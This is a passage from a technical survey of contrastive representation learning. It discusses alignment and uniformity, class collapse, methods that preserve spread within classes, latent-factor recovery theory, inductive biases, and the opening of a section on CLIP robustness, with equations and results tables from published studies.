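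InfoNCE splits into these two parts when there are many negatives. The logarithm separates the numerator of the softmax from its denominator. The numerator contributes the similarity of the positive pair, which is alignment in another form, since the squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their similarity. The denominator sums over the positive and $M$ negatives. Subtracting $\log M$ turns this sum into an average, in which the positive's single term matters less and less as $M$ grows. The limit is

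$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, e^{f(x)^\top f(x')/\tau}.$$

Perfect alignment minimises the left-hand term, and an even spread over the sphere minimises the right-hand term if the encoder can achieve it. No encoder can achieve both on a finite training set, because perfect alignment leaves one point per photograph and a finite number of points cannot cover a sphere evenly.

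Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10 with different mixtures of InfoNCE and the two measures. The most accurate encoders scored well on both measures. They also compared the best encoder trained with a standard contrastive loss with the best one trained on the two measures alone:

| Task | Contrastive loss | Alignment and uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 72.80% | 74.60% |
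| All of ImageNet | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 83.86% | 80.95% |

The two measures therefore account for most of the loss's benefit on images but less of it on text, where the positive pairs were neighbouring sentences.

In another experiment, they took an encoder trained at a poor temperature and continued training it on one or both measures. Training on alignment alone improved alignment but worsened uniformity and accuracy. Training on uniformity alone improved uniformity but worsened alignment and accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily only when they trained on both. They conclude that both properties affect accuracy causally. Because training on either measure alone worsened the other, the experiment cannot show how better alignment affects accuracy when uniformity stays fixed. It does show that extra invariance to the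 augmentations lowers accuracy if it reduces uniformity too much. All of these tests used ordinary test data, so they provide only indirect evidence about robustness.

### Equal scores with and without separable classes

The scattered encoder that Wang and colleagues constructed for their overlap theory has the best possible scores on both measures but leaves the classes mixed. To see why, suppose an encoder places two photographs of cars and two of pens at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, with every augmented view of a photograph landing on the same point. A straight line separates the classes if the cars are at north and east and the pens at south and west, but if the cars are at north and south and the pens at east and west, no straight line does, so a linear classifier gets at least one of the four wrong.

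Alignment is perfect in both arrangements. Uniformity is about −1.35 in both, because they use the same four points and differ only in which photograph sits at each point. The InfoNCE loss is also the same, since each photograph has two others at right angles to it and one opposite.

Something besides the two measures must therefore favour the useful arrangement. One candidate is the overlap between crops, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) argues that the explanation must also include the type of network, because some networks can represent one arrangement much more easily than the other.

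### When a whole class becomes one point

Supervised contrastive training removes this ambiguity by pairing different images of the same class, but it can also remove the variety within a class. In 2021, Graf and colleagues proved that the loss is lowest when all images of a class share one vector, which is called class collapse, and the class vectors are equally far apart. With ten classes, any two class vectors would then have a cosine similarity of −1/9. Class collapse leaves the classes perfectly separable, unlike the collapse that negatives prevent.

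A collapsed encoder is invariant to everything except the label, which is a problem when someone needs a distinction that the labels did not make. If an encoder trained to tell animals from vehicles gives every animal the same vector, no probe can later separate dogs from frogs. A rare subgroup is also indistinguishable from the rest of its class, so nobody can use the representation to find the subgroup or correct errors on it.

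Supervised contrastive training nevertheless did slightly better than cross-entropy on corrupted images. Khosla and colleagues report these results on ImageNet-C, where the corruption error is again relative to AlexNet's:

| Network | Loss | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 68.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised contrastive | 67.2 | 94.6 |
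| ResNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 52.4 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-200 | Supervised contrastive | 50.6 | 66.5 |

The relative error, which measures how much performance drops from clean to corrupted images, also improved, so better accuracy on clean images does not fully explain the gain. But the gain is small, and switching to the larger network lowered the corruption error about ten times as much as switching the loss did.

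Khosla and colleagues found no comparable benefit for transfer. After fine-tuning on 12 other datasets, the ResNet-50 averaged 84.3% with supervised contrastive pre-training and 84.7% with cross-entropy. But fine-tuning changes the whole encoder, so it can rebuild distinctions that pre-training lost.

### Adding a loss that ignores the labels

*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (Islam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) added a self-supervised contrastive loss, like SimCLR's, to supervised training so that images of the same class would again repel each other to some degree.

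A frozen ResNet-50 trained with both supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses was 5.63 points more accurate under a linear probe than one trained with cross-entropy, averaged over 12 datasets that included satellite images, medical scans and sketches. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the advantage to 0.43 points, or 1.48 with only 1,000 training images. The added loss thus seems to make useful distinctions easier for a linear probe to use, though a network fine-tuned on enough new data can learn them without it.

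Stronger augmentation does not explain the result. A cross-entropy network trained, like the contrastive networks, with colour changes, greyscale and blur improved by only 0.24 points under the linear probe. In networks trained with cross-entropy plus the self-supervised loss, ImageNet accuracy was highest when the self-supervised loss had a weight of 1, while transfer was best at a weight of 2 and declined at higher weights.

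Islam and colleagues attribute the better transfer to greater variation within classes, but their evidence for this is weaker than the transfer results. The contrastive networks' classes looked more spread out than the cross-entropy network's in two-dimensional plots, but such plots distort distances. The final layers of the contrastive networks were also more similar to their early layers, which suggests they kept more low-level detail such as texture. Either the variation within classes or the low-level detail could improve transfer.

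They also tested robustness on ImageNet's own classes. In the table, "new tasks" means accuracy on the 12 other datasets with five labelled examples per class. They measured this accuracy with a smaller network. The ImageNet-C column gives the error rate without dividing it by AlexNet's.

| Training | Clean ImageNet | New tasks | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 60.0% | 35.8% | 60.8% |
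| Self-supervised only | 66.1% | 61.2% | 26.5% | 68.9% |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.3% | 62.8% | 42.0% | 54.2% |
| Cross-entropy and self-supervised | 77.5% | 63.7% | 41.0% | 54.3% |
| Supervised contrastive and self-supervised | 77.1% | 63.5% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

In Islam and colleagues' table, supervised contrastive training lowers the ImageNet-C error by 6.6 points, far more than in Khosla and colleagues' comparison, where it lowered plain error by at most about 1.4 points. Augmentation may account for much of the difference. Khosla and colleagues found that, for each network, the same augmentation scheme worked best with both losses. Islam and colleagues trained the cross-entropy network with weaker augmentations than the contrastive networks, and they tested cross-entropy with stronger augmentation only on transfer. Blur is both a contrastive augmentation and an ImageNet-C corruption,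 so the 6.6 points probably overstate the loss's contribution.

The two supervised contrastive rows give the more telling comparison. Adding the self-supervised loss slightly raised accuracy on new tasks, but it didn't improve accuracy on corrupted images and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. Apparently, spread that helps with new classes doesn't necessarily help with altered images of the old ones.

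### Spread in the right places

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, set out to explain why the added loss helps transfer. (This is Mayee Chen's group at Stanford, not the team behind SimCLR.) They combined a supervised contrastive loss with an InfoNCE loss whose negatives all come from the anchor's own class:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\left(-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(a(x))/\tau}}{\sum_{x^+} e^{f(x)^\top f(x^+)/\tau}}\right).$$

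Here $a(x)$ is an augmented copy of the image $x$, the sum runs over other images of the same class, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. The supervised part pulls a dog and a frog together because both are animals, and the other part pushes them apart.

This tug-of-war can settle between complete collapse and a uniform spread that ignores the classes, rather than jumping from one to the other. Chen and colleagues proved this in a simplified case with two classes, each split evenly between two points. For a range of $\alpha$ starting at 2/3, separating the two points gives a lower loss than either extreme. The best angle between them is zero at 2/3 and grows with $\alpha$. On CIFAR-10, they found that classes collapsed at low $\alpha$, spread out in a narrow middle range, and broke up at high $\alpha$.

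Spread alone is not enough, just as uniformity was not enough in the example with cars and pens. If a dog and a frog trade places within the animal class, the distances stay the same and so does the loss, so an encoder could spread the animals widely while mixing dogs and frogs at random. In *Improving Transfer and Robustness in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, a summary for a wider audience, Chen, Fu and colleagues call this property of the loss invariance under permutations within a class. They treat breaking it as a separate problem from creating spread.

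They propose two ways to break it. One is augmentation, which helps if the encoder gives similar vectors to similar augmented images, because two images of dogs then tend to get nearby vectors. The other is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs the image from it. Reconstruction requires the vector to record how a dog differs from a frog. Their method, Thanos, appends this vector to the contrastive representation. Their theory bounds the error in telling subclasses apart by the ratio of the spread within a subclass to the spread of the whole class. The largest ratio they measured was 1.94 with supervised contrastive training, 1.05 with the within-class loss and augmentation, and 1.03 with the autoencoder.

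To test transfer, they trained encoders on coarse labels and fitted linear probes to finer ones. They used two coarse and ten fine classes for CIFAR-10, and 20 coarse and 100 fine classes for CIFAR-100. The averages cover five datasets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 51.8% | 56.1% | 59.4% |
| With ordinary InfoNCE added | 77.6% | 55.7% | 65.2% |
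| With within-class InfoNCE added | 77.1% | 58.7% | 66.7% |
| With the autoencoder added | 71.7% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| With both additions (Thanos) | 79.1% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| InfoNCE alone, without labels | 77.6% | 60.5% | 67.6% |
| Autoencoder alone | 71.4% | 62.9% | 67.8% |

The within-class loss added 7.3 points on average, the autoencoder 9.3, and the two together 11.1. Most of the benefit of the within-class loss came from CIFAR-10, where it added 25.3 points, compared with 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues explain that classes collapse more easily when there are only two. Removing augmentation lowered performance by 35.4 points, which supports the claim that spread helps little without the right arrangement.

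The last two rows put these gains in proportion. InfoNCE without any labels beats supervised contrastive training by 8 points, which means much of the improvement comes from undoing damage that the coarse labels caused. The autoencoder does as well on its own, without a self-supervised contrastive loss, so preserving detail seems to matter more here than how it is preserved.

They also measured worst-group performance, a classifier's result on the subgroup it handles worst. They clustered the representation to guess the subgroups, then used GroupDRO, which trains a classifier to do well on the worst of the groups it is given. JTT, an earlier method, also needs no subgroup labels. The figures are accuracies, except for skin lesions, where they are areas under the ROC curve.

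| Method | Bird images | Skin lesions | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 83.8 | 91.8 | 77.9 |
| Supervised contrastive | 86.8 | 93.3 | 66.1 |
| Thanos | 88.6 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| GroupDRO with true subgroup labels | 90.7 | 92.3 | 88.9 |

Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7 points over JTT, though the figures in their table give 5.7. Either way, most of the gain comes from the celebrity faces. Compared with supervised contrastive training, Thanos scores 1.8 points higher on birds and 23.3 higher on faces, but 0.7 lower on skin lesions. These results do not separate the contributions of the within-class loss and the autoencoder.

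It is also unclear whether better knowledge of the subgroups produced the gains. On faces, the score for recovering the true subgroups rose only from 19.4 to 24.8 out of 100, yet worst-group accuracy rose sharply. On birds, recovery improved by 11.9 points, but accuracy hardly changed. Thanos even beat GroupDRO trained with the true subgroup labels on two of the three datasets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that better recovery does not always come with better robustness.

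### How much spread is best

Later theory covers any number of classes. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) analyse a supervised contrastive loss with weight $1-\alpha$ plus a self-supervised one with weight $\alpha$. They prove that when this combined loss is minimised, the variance within classes and the variance between class averages add up to 1, so more variety within classes means less separation between them.

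With $m$ classes and many images in each, the classes avoid collapse only if

$$\alpha > \frac{m}{m-1+\exp\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\tau}\right)}.$$

For ten classes, the threshold is 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5. At the commonly used temperature of 0.1, it is close to zero, so even a small self-supervised share prevents total collapse.

Lee and colleagues criticise the within-class loss of *Perfectly Balanced* because, used alone, it can be lowest when images of the same class lie further apart than images of different classes. They recommend the ordinary self-supervised loss instead. But *Perfectly Balanced* pairs the within-class loss with a supervised one, and in Chen and colleagues' transfer tests the within-class version did slightly better on average than ordinary InfoNCE.

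Lee and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with different values of $\alpha$ and fitted linear probes on 11 other datasets:

| Self-supervised share ($\alpha$) | Variance within classes | Average transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1% |

A moderate amount of variety within a class works best, but near-total collapse lowers transfer performance by only about one point. The drop is probably this small because variance was measured after the projection head and transfer before it. The encoder can keep distinctions within a class that the head discards, as it does with information about rotation in SimCLR.

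### Tight classes or varied ones

Tight clusters help a classifier resist wrong labels, while spread within a class helps with transfer and perhaps with rare subgroups. Most of the evidence suggests that the best amount of spread depends on the kind of robustness. Ignoring the differences between cars helps a classifier handle blurred or mislabelled cars, but a classifier that must learn to tell car models apart needs those differences.

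Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found a similar division in networks trained with cross-entropy. They compared layers of one network by how tightly each grouped its classes. Tighter layers were better at detecting images that belonged to none of the training classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse for learning new classes (−0.60). These correlations alone do not show that tightness is the cause, because later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways. To do well at both tasks, they assign them to different layers. An added loss term pushes each vector in the encoder away from its nearest neighbour, much as a uniformity loss would, and a fixed projector on top encourages tight classes. They report that the network does well at both.

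The two demands, tightness and spread, are also more compatible than they sound. The label-noise theorem by Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman requires compact subclasses, but it doesn't require a whole class to sit at one point. *Perfectly Balanced* aims for the same arrangement, with dogs close to dogs, frogs close to frogs, and a gap between the two groups. Nobody has yet measured label noise, corruptions, transfer and subgroup accuracy on a single series of encoders that differ only in spread, though Lee and colleagues' set-up would make this fairly easy.

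A conflict remains where a subgroup is small, because an encoder that keeps the subgroup distinct lets a classifier learn what is special about it, including mistakes in its labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cat photographs show a rare breed, and 15 of those 20 are labeled "dog". If all cats share one vector, the labels on the other 980 outweigh the errors. If the breed has its own cluster, the classifier learns to label it "dog". In the ten-class example for the label-noise theorem, the tolerable share of wrong labels likewise falls to 47% when the largest subclass is ten times the size of the smallest.

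## Recovering the factors behind the data, and the part played by the encoder

Repulsion spreads the images of a class apart but does not determine which of them end up close together. On the recovery account, the positive pairs determine this so precisely that the representation reproduces the factors that generated the images, such as an object's shape, its position and the lighting. Such an encoder would record the lighting accurately instead of being invariant to it, and a classifier could then discard that information.

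### Running the generator backwards

The best-known proof comes from Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assume that every image comes from a hidden vector $z$ of latent variables, the factors that can differ between images. The latent vectors lie evenly spread over a sphere, and an unknown generator $g$ turns each one into an image. The generator must be injective, which means that two different latent vectors never produce the same image. A positive pair consists of the images of $z$ and of another latent vector $\tilde z$, which follows the distribution

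$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = C^{-1} e^{\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z}.$$

This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Partners close to the anchor are the most likely, and a larger $\kappa$ keeps them closer, but any point on the sphere can be a partner.

The encoder $f$ receives only the images, so its representation of the image that $z$ produces is $h(z) = f(g(z))$. With an unlimited number of negatives, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and a distribution proportional to $e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match, which requires $h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)$ to be a fixed multiple of $z^\top \tilde z$. Two latent vectors 60 degrees apart must therefore have representations 60 degrees apart. The only maps of a sphere that preserve every angle are rotations and reflections,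 so the encoder has undone the generator except for a rotation or reflection.

The loss here is lowest when the encoder places images at distances that reflect how often they occur together, and the encoder stays sensitive to everything that varies within a pair. Perfect alignment is not optimal because any two latent vectors can form a positive pair, so an encoder that made all pairs coincide would collapse, mapping every image to the same point.

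Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with ten latent variables and a random neural network as the generator. When their assumptions held, a linear regression from the representation explained 99.4% of the variation in the true latents. A regression from the raw observations explained 67.0%, and one from an encoder trained on the true latents explained 99.7%. When the distribution of the pairs or of the latents violated the assumptions, the regression from the representation still explained between 98.1% and 99.9%. Recovery dropped sharply only when the latents were bunched more tightly than the positive pairs, because positives then look just like negatives. Nobody can compute these scores for ordinary photographs, because their true factors are unknown.

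### Content that stays and style that goes

Crops and colour shifts do not nudge every factor a little. They change some and leave others exactly as they were. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, therefore divide the latent variables into content, which both views of an image share, and style, which may differ between them. Style may depend on content, as the background of an animal photograph depends on the animal. They study the loss

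$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(f(x)),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are two views of an image. The entropy $H$ is high when the outputs are evenly spread, so the loss combines alignment with a form of uniformity, much as InfoNCE does with many negatives.

They prove that if the encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables, minimising this loss yields a representation that contains all of the content and none of the style. If an output depended on style, it would differ within some pairs, so alignment would be imperfect. If the representation lacked part of the content, adding that part would spread the outputs further without disturbing alignment. The theorem identifies content only as a block. The representation can be any smooth, invertible function of the content variables, so a linear classifier may have trouble using it.

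The encoder can therefore keep information about lighting under Zimmermann and colleagues' assumptions and discard it under von Kügelgen and colleagues', although the losses are nearly the same, because the pairs differ. If augmentation changes lighting but not shape, an encoder can align every pair perfectly by using shape and ignoring lighting. If both vary within pairs, it has no constant factor to use. The content–style theorem in effect proves the invariance account for idealised data.

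In simulations with five content and five style variables, a non-linear regression recovered content almost perfectly in all four settings, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Style scored only 0.07 in the simplest setting but 0.80 when it depended on content. In that case, even a representation that is perfectly invariant to style can score highly, because a probe can predict style from content, such as "snow" from "polar bear". A probe's success at predicting the domain therefore does not prove that the encoder is sensitive to it. But style also scored 0.37 in a setting where it was independent of content, so training had not removed it completely.

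Von Kügelgen and colleagues then rendered images of seven kinds of object, including teapots and horses, and trained a ResNet-18 on them with InfoNCE. The table shows how well each factor could be predicted from the representation, where 1 is perfect. Guessing the object's class would score about 0.14.

| Augmentation | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
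|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

None of these augmentations changes an object's class, so class is always part of the content, which the theorem implies the encoder should keep. But with small crops as the only augmentation, the encoder kept only the background colour, the same shortcut that Chen and colleagues had found with photographs. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, and class became perfectly predictable.

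In the last row, where both augmentations are used, the spotlight's position scored 0.93, even though the researchers sampled it independently of class. This conflicts with Von Kügelgen and colleagues' description of class as the only content left. Cropping moves the object within the frame but does not change where shadows fall on it, so the direction of the light may in practice be content too. When the researchers changed the true positions and hues before rendering, instead of altering the finished image, class again scored 1.00 and the spotlight's position only 0.07. The theorem describes changes to the factors themselves much better than changes to pixels.

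The encoder's number of outputs also matters. In the simulations, an encoder with too few outputs kept only a mixture of the content, and one with too many used the extra outputs to encode style, which raises the entropy. Representation size had a similar effect in Shen and colleagues' four-image example.

### The diversity condition

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, call the two positions the Invariance Explanation and the Recovery Explanation, and argue that recovery is the more complete explanation. They object that invariance does not specify which factors are a nuisance. The choice of augmentations determines this implicitly, and a later task may need a factor that was treated as irrelevant.

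They also ask what the positive pairs must be like for recovery to work. Their diversity condition requires that, for almost every anchor $z$ and every region $A$ of the latent space,

$$P(\tilde z \in A \mid z) = 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad P(z \in A) = 0.$$

An anchor's positive partner must have some chance, however small, of appearing anywhere the data can, as it does in Zimmermann and colleagues' pairs.

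Ordinary augmentations are far from meeting this condition. If the kind of animal is one of the generating factors, the condition requires augmentations that occasionally turn a cat into a dog. Crops and colour changes never do this, although a crop can make it unclear which animal is shown. The theory of augmentation overlap, which explains how classes cluster, requires nearly the opposite, that pairs hardly ever mix two classes.

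To show what goes wrong, Zaliaduonis and colleagues split the latent vector into a part $u$ that stays fixed within pairs and a part $v$ that varies. They consider an encoder that multiplies $v$ by $\lambda$ and rescales the result to length one. Suppose $u$ has length 0.6 and $v$ has length 0.8, and the partner has the same $u$ but a $v$ at right angles to the anchor's. With exact recovery ($\lambda = 1$), the similarity of the pair is $0.36$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is $0.36/(0.36 + 0.25 \times 0.64)$, or about 0.69. Shrinking $v$ improves alignment and, for $\lambda$ just below 1, barely worsens uniformity, so some distorted representation always has a lower loss than exact recovery.

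The invariance account predicts a representation that gives less weight to whatever the augmentations change, though Zaliaduonis and colleagues present this as a failure that a suitable encoder has to correct. Ordinary augmentations leave some factors fixed, so by their theorem the standard loss pushes towards invariance in practice.

The experiments used three-dimensional latent vectors of length one and five generators. The researchers compared a general-purpose encoder, a plain fully connected network, with encoders designed to invert each generator. To violate the condition, they held one latent coordinate fixed within each pair. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear regression that predicts the latents.

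| Generator | Condition met: general encoder | Violated: general encoder | Violated: general encoder, corrected loss | Violated: inverse encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Piecewise rotations | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |

The corrected loss draws an anchor's negatives only from points that share its fixed coordinate, so this coordinate no longer helps identify the positive. Exact recovery then achieves the lowest loss, but so do other solutions. For photographs, the nearest equivalent is to use additional augmented copies of the anchor as negatives, which pushes apart the same views that ordinary training pulls together.

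Violating the condition also reversed the relation between loss and recovery. With the identity generator, the general encoder had a loss of 5.71 and an $R^2$ of 0.06, while the inverse encoder had a higher loss, 6.06, but an $R^2$ of 0.99. In a test with ten latent coordinates and a linear generator, fixing one coordinate lowered the general encoder's $R^2$ from 0.97 to 0.02.

These low scores probably overstate how much information the encoder lost. A representation that recorded only the fixed coordinate, in linear form, would score about 0.33 in three dimensions, so a score of 0.06 means a linear model could not recover even that coordinate accurately. This is consistent with the content–style theorem, which allows any invertible distortion of the content. The encoder may well have kept the coordinate in a form that only a non-linear regression could recover.

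The success of the inverse encoders is also of limited use, because they rely on knowledge of how the data were generated. The one for the spiral, for instance, unwinds it using the true number of turns. Nobody knows the generator of real photographs well enough to build such an encoder for them.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues used SimCLR to train three encoders, each with about 11 million parameters, on real images from CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 slides small filters across an image, a design that suits pictures. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, here four pixels wide, and learns how to relate them. A fully connected network treats the pixels as a list. Over five runs per setting, a linear probe was most accurate on ResNet-18 and least accurate on the fully connected network, whatever the augmentations. Every encoder did best with all the augmentations, although cropping alone was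 nearly as good for the fully connected network. Removing crops from the full set substantially widened the gap between ResNet-18 and the fully connected network.

The ranking alone is weak evidence, since networks designed for images tend to do better on images under any training. The widening gap is more informative, and it fits the idea that the encoder matters more when the pairs are less varied. But even the full set of augmentations violates the diversity condition, and the researchers ranked the sets by judgement instead of measuring their diversity. Crops also create overlap between images of one class, so removing them should hurt performance under the clustering account too.

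### What recovery would do for robustness

None of these theorems is about accuracy under new conditions, and the experiments did not test it. The consequences have to be worked out.

If an encoder recovered every factor up to a rotation, different groups of factors would occupy perpendicular directions. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh derived this structure as a requirement for generalising to new combinations of factors. Recovery would therefore produce robustness in the way that Shen and colleagues describe, through a classifier that does not use lighting even though the representation still contains information about it. The same risk would also remain, because the classifier could use lighting if it predicted the labels in training. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a result that using content alone is optimal when style can change adversarially, but add that style can improve predictions as long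 as it stays correlated with the task.

The theorems also constrain the encoder only on images that the generator produces in training. If fog never appears in those images, they don't determine how the encoder represents a foggy street. Blur and noise destroy information, so two different sharp photographs can become practically identical when blurred, and no encoder can then recover which one the blurred image came from. The recovery account is therefore weakest for the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and more promising for new combinations of familiar factors such as viewpoint and lighting.

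### Equal losses, unequal representations

Zaliaduonis and colleagues needed the right encoder to rescue recovery. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues, makes a broader case that no explanation based only on the loss and the augmentations can be complete. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency of a network or a training procedure to find some solutions before others. (Saunshi also led the 2019 work on latent classes.)

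The simplest example uses inputs that are lists of 1s and −1s, with a label that depends only on the first few entries. Augmentation leaves those entries alone and multiplies all the others by the same random number between 0 and 1. Although this changes only entries that are irrelevant to the label, it preserves their signs because the multiplier is positive. A flexible encoder can therefore use the signs to identify the original input and assign it any vector.

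| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be ideal | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Same network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The two constructed encoders have the same loss, although one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than a coin toss. Among the trained encoders, the linear one has the worst loss and the best accuracy. It classifies best because a linear map cannot extract a sign, so for this encoder the shrunken entries vary between views. The correlation between views is 1 for the entries that matter and 0.75 for the rest, and a linear encoder gets its lowest loss by keeping the entries that agree best. It becomes invariant to the irrelevant entries because it can't use their signs to identify inputs.

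Saunshi and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose that no two inputs can produce the same augmented view, the two classes are equally common, and the representation has few dimensions compared with the number of inputs. Then for any encoder there is another whose loss is no higher but whose accuracy is close to guessing. One can build it by shuffling which input receives which vector, much as cars and pens could trade places on the circle without changing alignment or uniformity.

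They then used CIFAR-10 to train ResNet-18, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, the three had similar accuracy at similar losses, but they differed more without crops and flips. Next, they made the views of different photographs completely distinct by adding a few "hash pixels" to each image, a pseudorandom pattern that identifies the photograph and survives augmentation. The transformer and MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than ResNet-18, but a classifier on their representations did little better than guessing. ResNet-18's loss hardly fell by comparison, and its classification accuracy was as good as before.

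The hash pixels stay the same in both views, so they are content by von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition, and the encoder with the lowest loss should record them. ResNet-18 did not use them, even though doing so would have lowered the loss, so its insensitivity to them cannot have come from the loss.

The encoder can still matter when the augmentations are strong, despite the similar results with full augmentation. Saunshi and colleagues used a modified training procedure and a small change to the ResNet to deliberately produce representations that had a low loss under the full augmentations but classified poorly. Ordinary training evidently avoids such solutions, and the value of the loss alone does not explain why.

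### Do the augmented views really overlap?

The theories of clustering and of connectivity in the augmentation graph both rely on different images producing matching views. Saunshi and colleagues checked this by training a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 training photographs in one CIFAR-10 class an augmented view came from. Averaged over the classes, it was right on more than 99.5% of new augmentations of the same photographs. Even heavily cropped pictures of two cars apparently differ enough, perhaps in paint or lighting, for a network to tell them apart.

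This is a serious problem for the guarantee that HaoChen, Wei and colleagues derived from the augmentation graph. If no views matched, the graph would split into a separate piece for each photograph and the guarantee would be empty. With a few matches, it is still very weak. One of its terms divides the encoder's excess loss (its loss above the minimum) by the square of a gap between eigenvalues. When a classifier can identify the source of all but 0.5% of views, that gap is at most about 0.01, so its square is at most about 0.0001. For an encoder only 0.0001 above the minimum loss, the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate could then be on the order of 100%.

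The test does not prove that real augmentations never overlap. HaoChen and colleagues' graph includes photographs outside the training set, which might link two photographs that share no view. Telling 5,000 known photographs apart is also much easier than telling all possible photographs apart. Saunshi and colleagues conclude only that practice may be closer to the case without overlap than people think.

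Their experiments on text are harder to reconcile with the overlap theories. They trained three encoders on news articles with four topics. One averages a learned vector for each word, and the other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, read the words in order. When the two views of an article could be its first half or its second half, the averaging encoder reached about 90% accuracy, while the other two lowered the loss but classified badly. Allowing the complete article as a third possible view corrected the problem in both encoders. This change can only reduce the chance that two articles yield the same view, so under the overlap theories it should not have helped.

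The overlap theories can survive if two views count as overlapping when the encoder cannot easily tell them apart, even if they are not identical. Two crops of wheels differ in their pixels, but a network that is slow to pick up such differences will treat them as nearly the same and give the two cars similar representations. HaoChen and Ma (2022) developed such a theory in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, in reply to Saunshi and colleagues. They show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others in the data. The representation can then have far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters, which is more realistic than the earlier theory. Whether two photographs are connected would then depend on the network as well as the augmentations. Shen and colleagues estimated connectivity with separately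 trained classifiers, so their estimates need not match the connections that matter for the encoder they are meant to explain.

A robustness gain measured with one architecture may therefore not carry over to another, even if the loss, data and augmentations stay the same. As a small example, ResNet-18's insensitivity to hash pixels came from the network, and Mason and colleagues deliberately tried to build more of this insensitivity into their modular networks. Most experiments on contrastive robustness used some form of ResNet, so they measured the combined effect of the loss and that family of encoders.

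## Image–text models: the loss or the training data

CLIP combines a contrastive loss with training images far more varied than ImageNet's, so its unusual robustness could come from either. OpenAI trained the original models on 400 million image–caption pairs. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected ImageNet test set, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6.

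During training, an image encoder turns each photograph in a batch into a vector $u_i$, and a text encoder turns its caption into a vector $v_i$. The loss applies InfoNCE in both directions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The left-hand term is low when a photograph matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is low when a caption matches its own photograph better than the other photographs.

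The trained model can classify images without a labelled training set, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model assigns an image to the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image's vector.

### Accuracy beyond what ImageNet predicts

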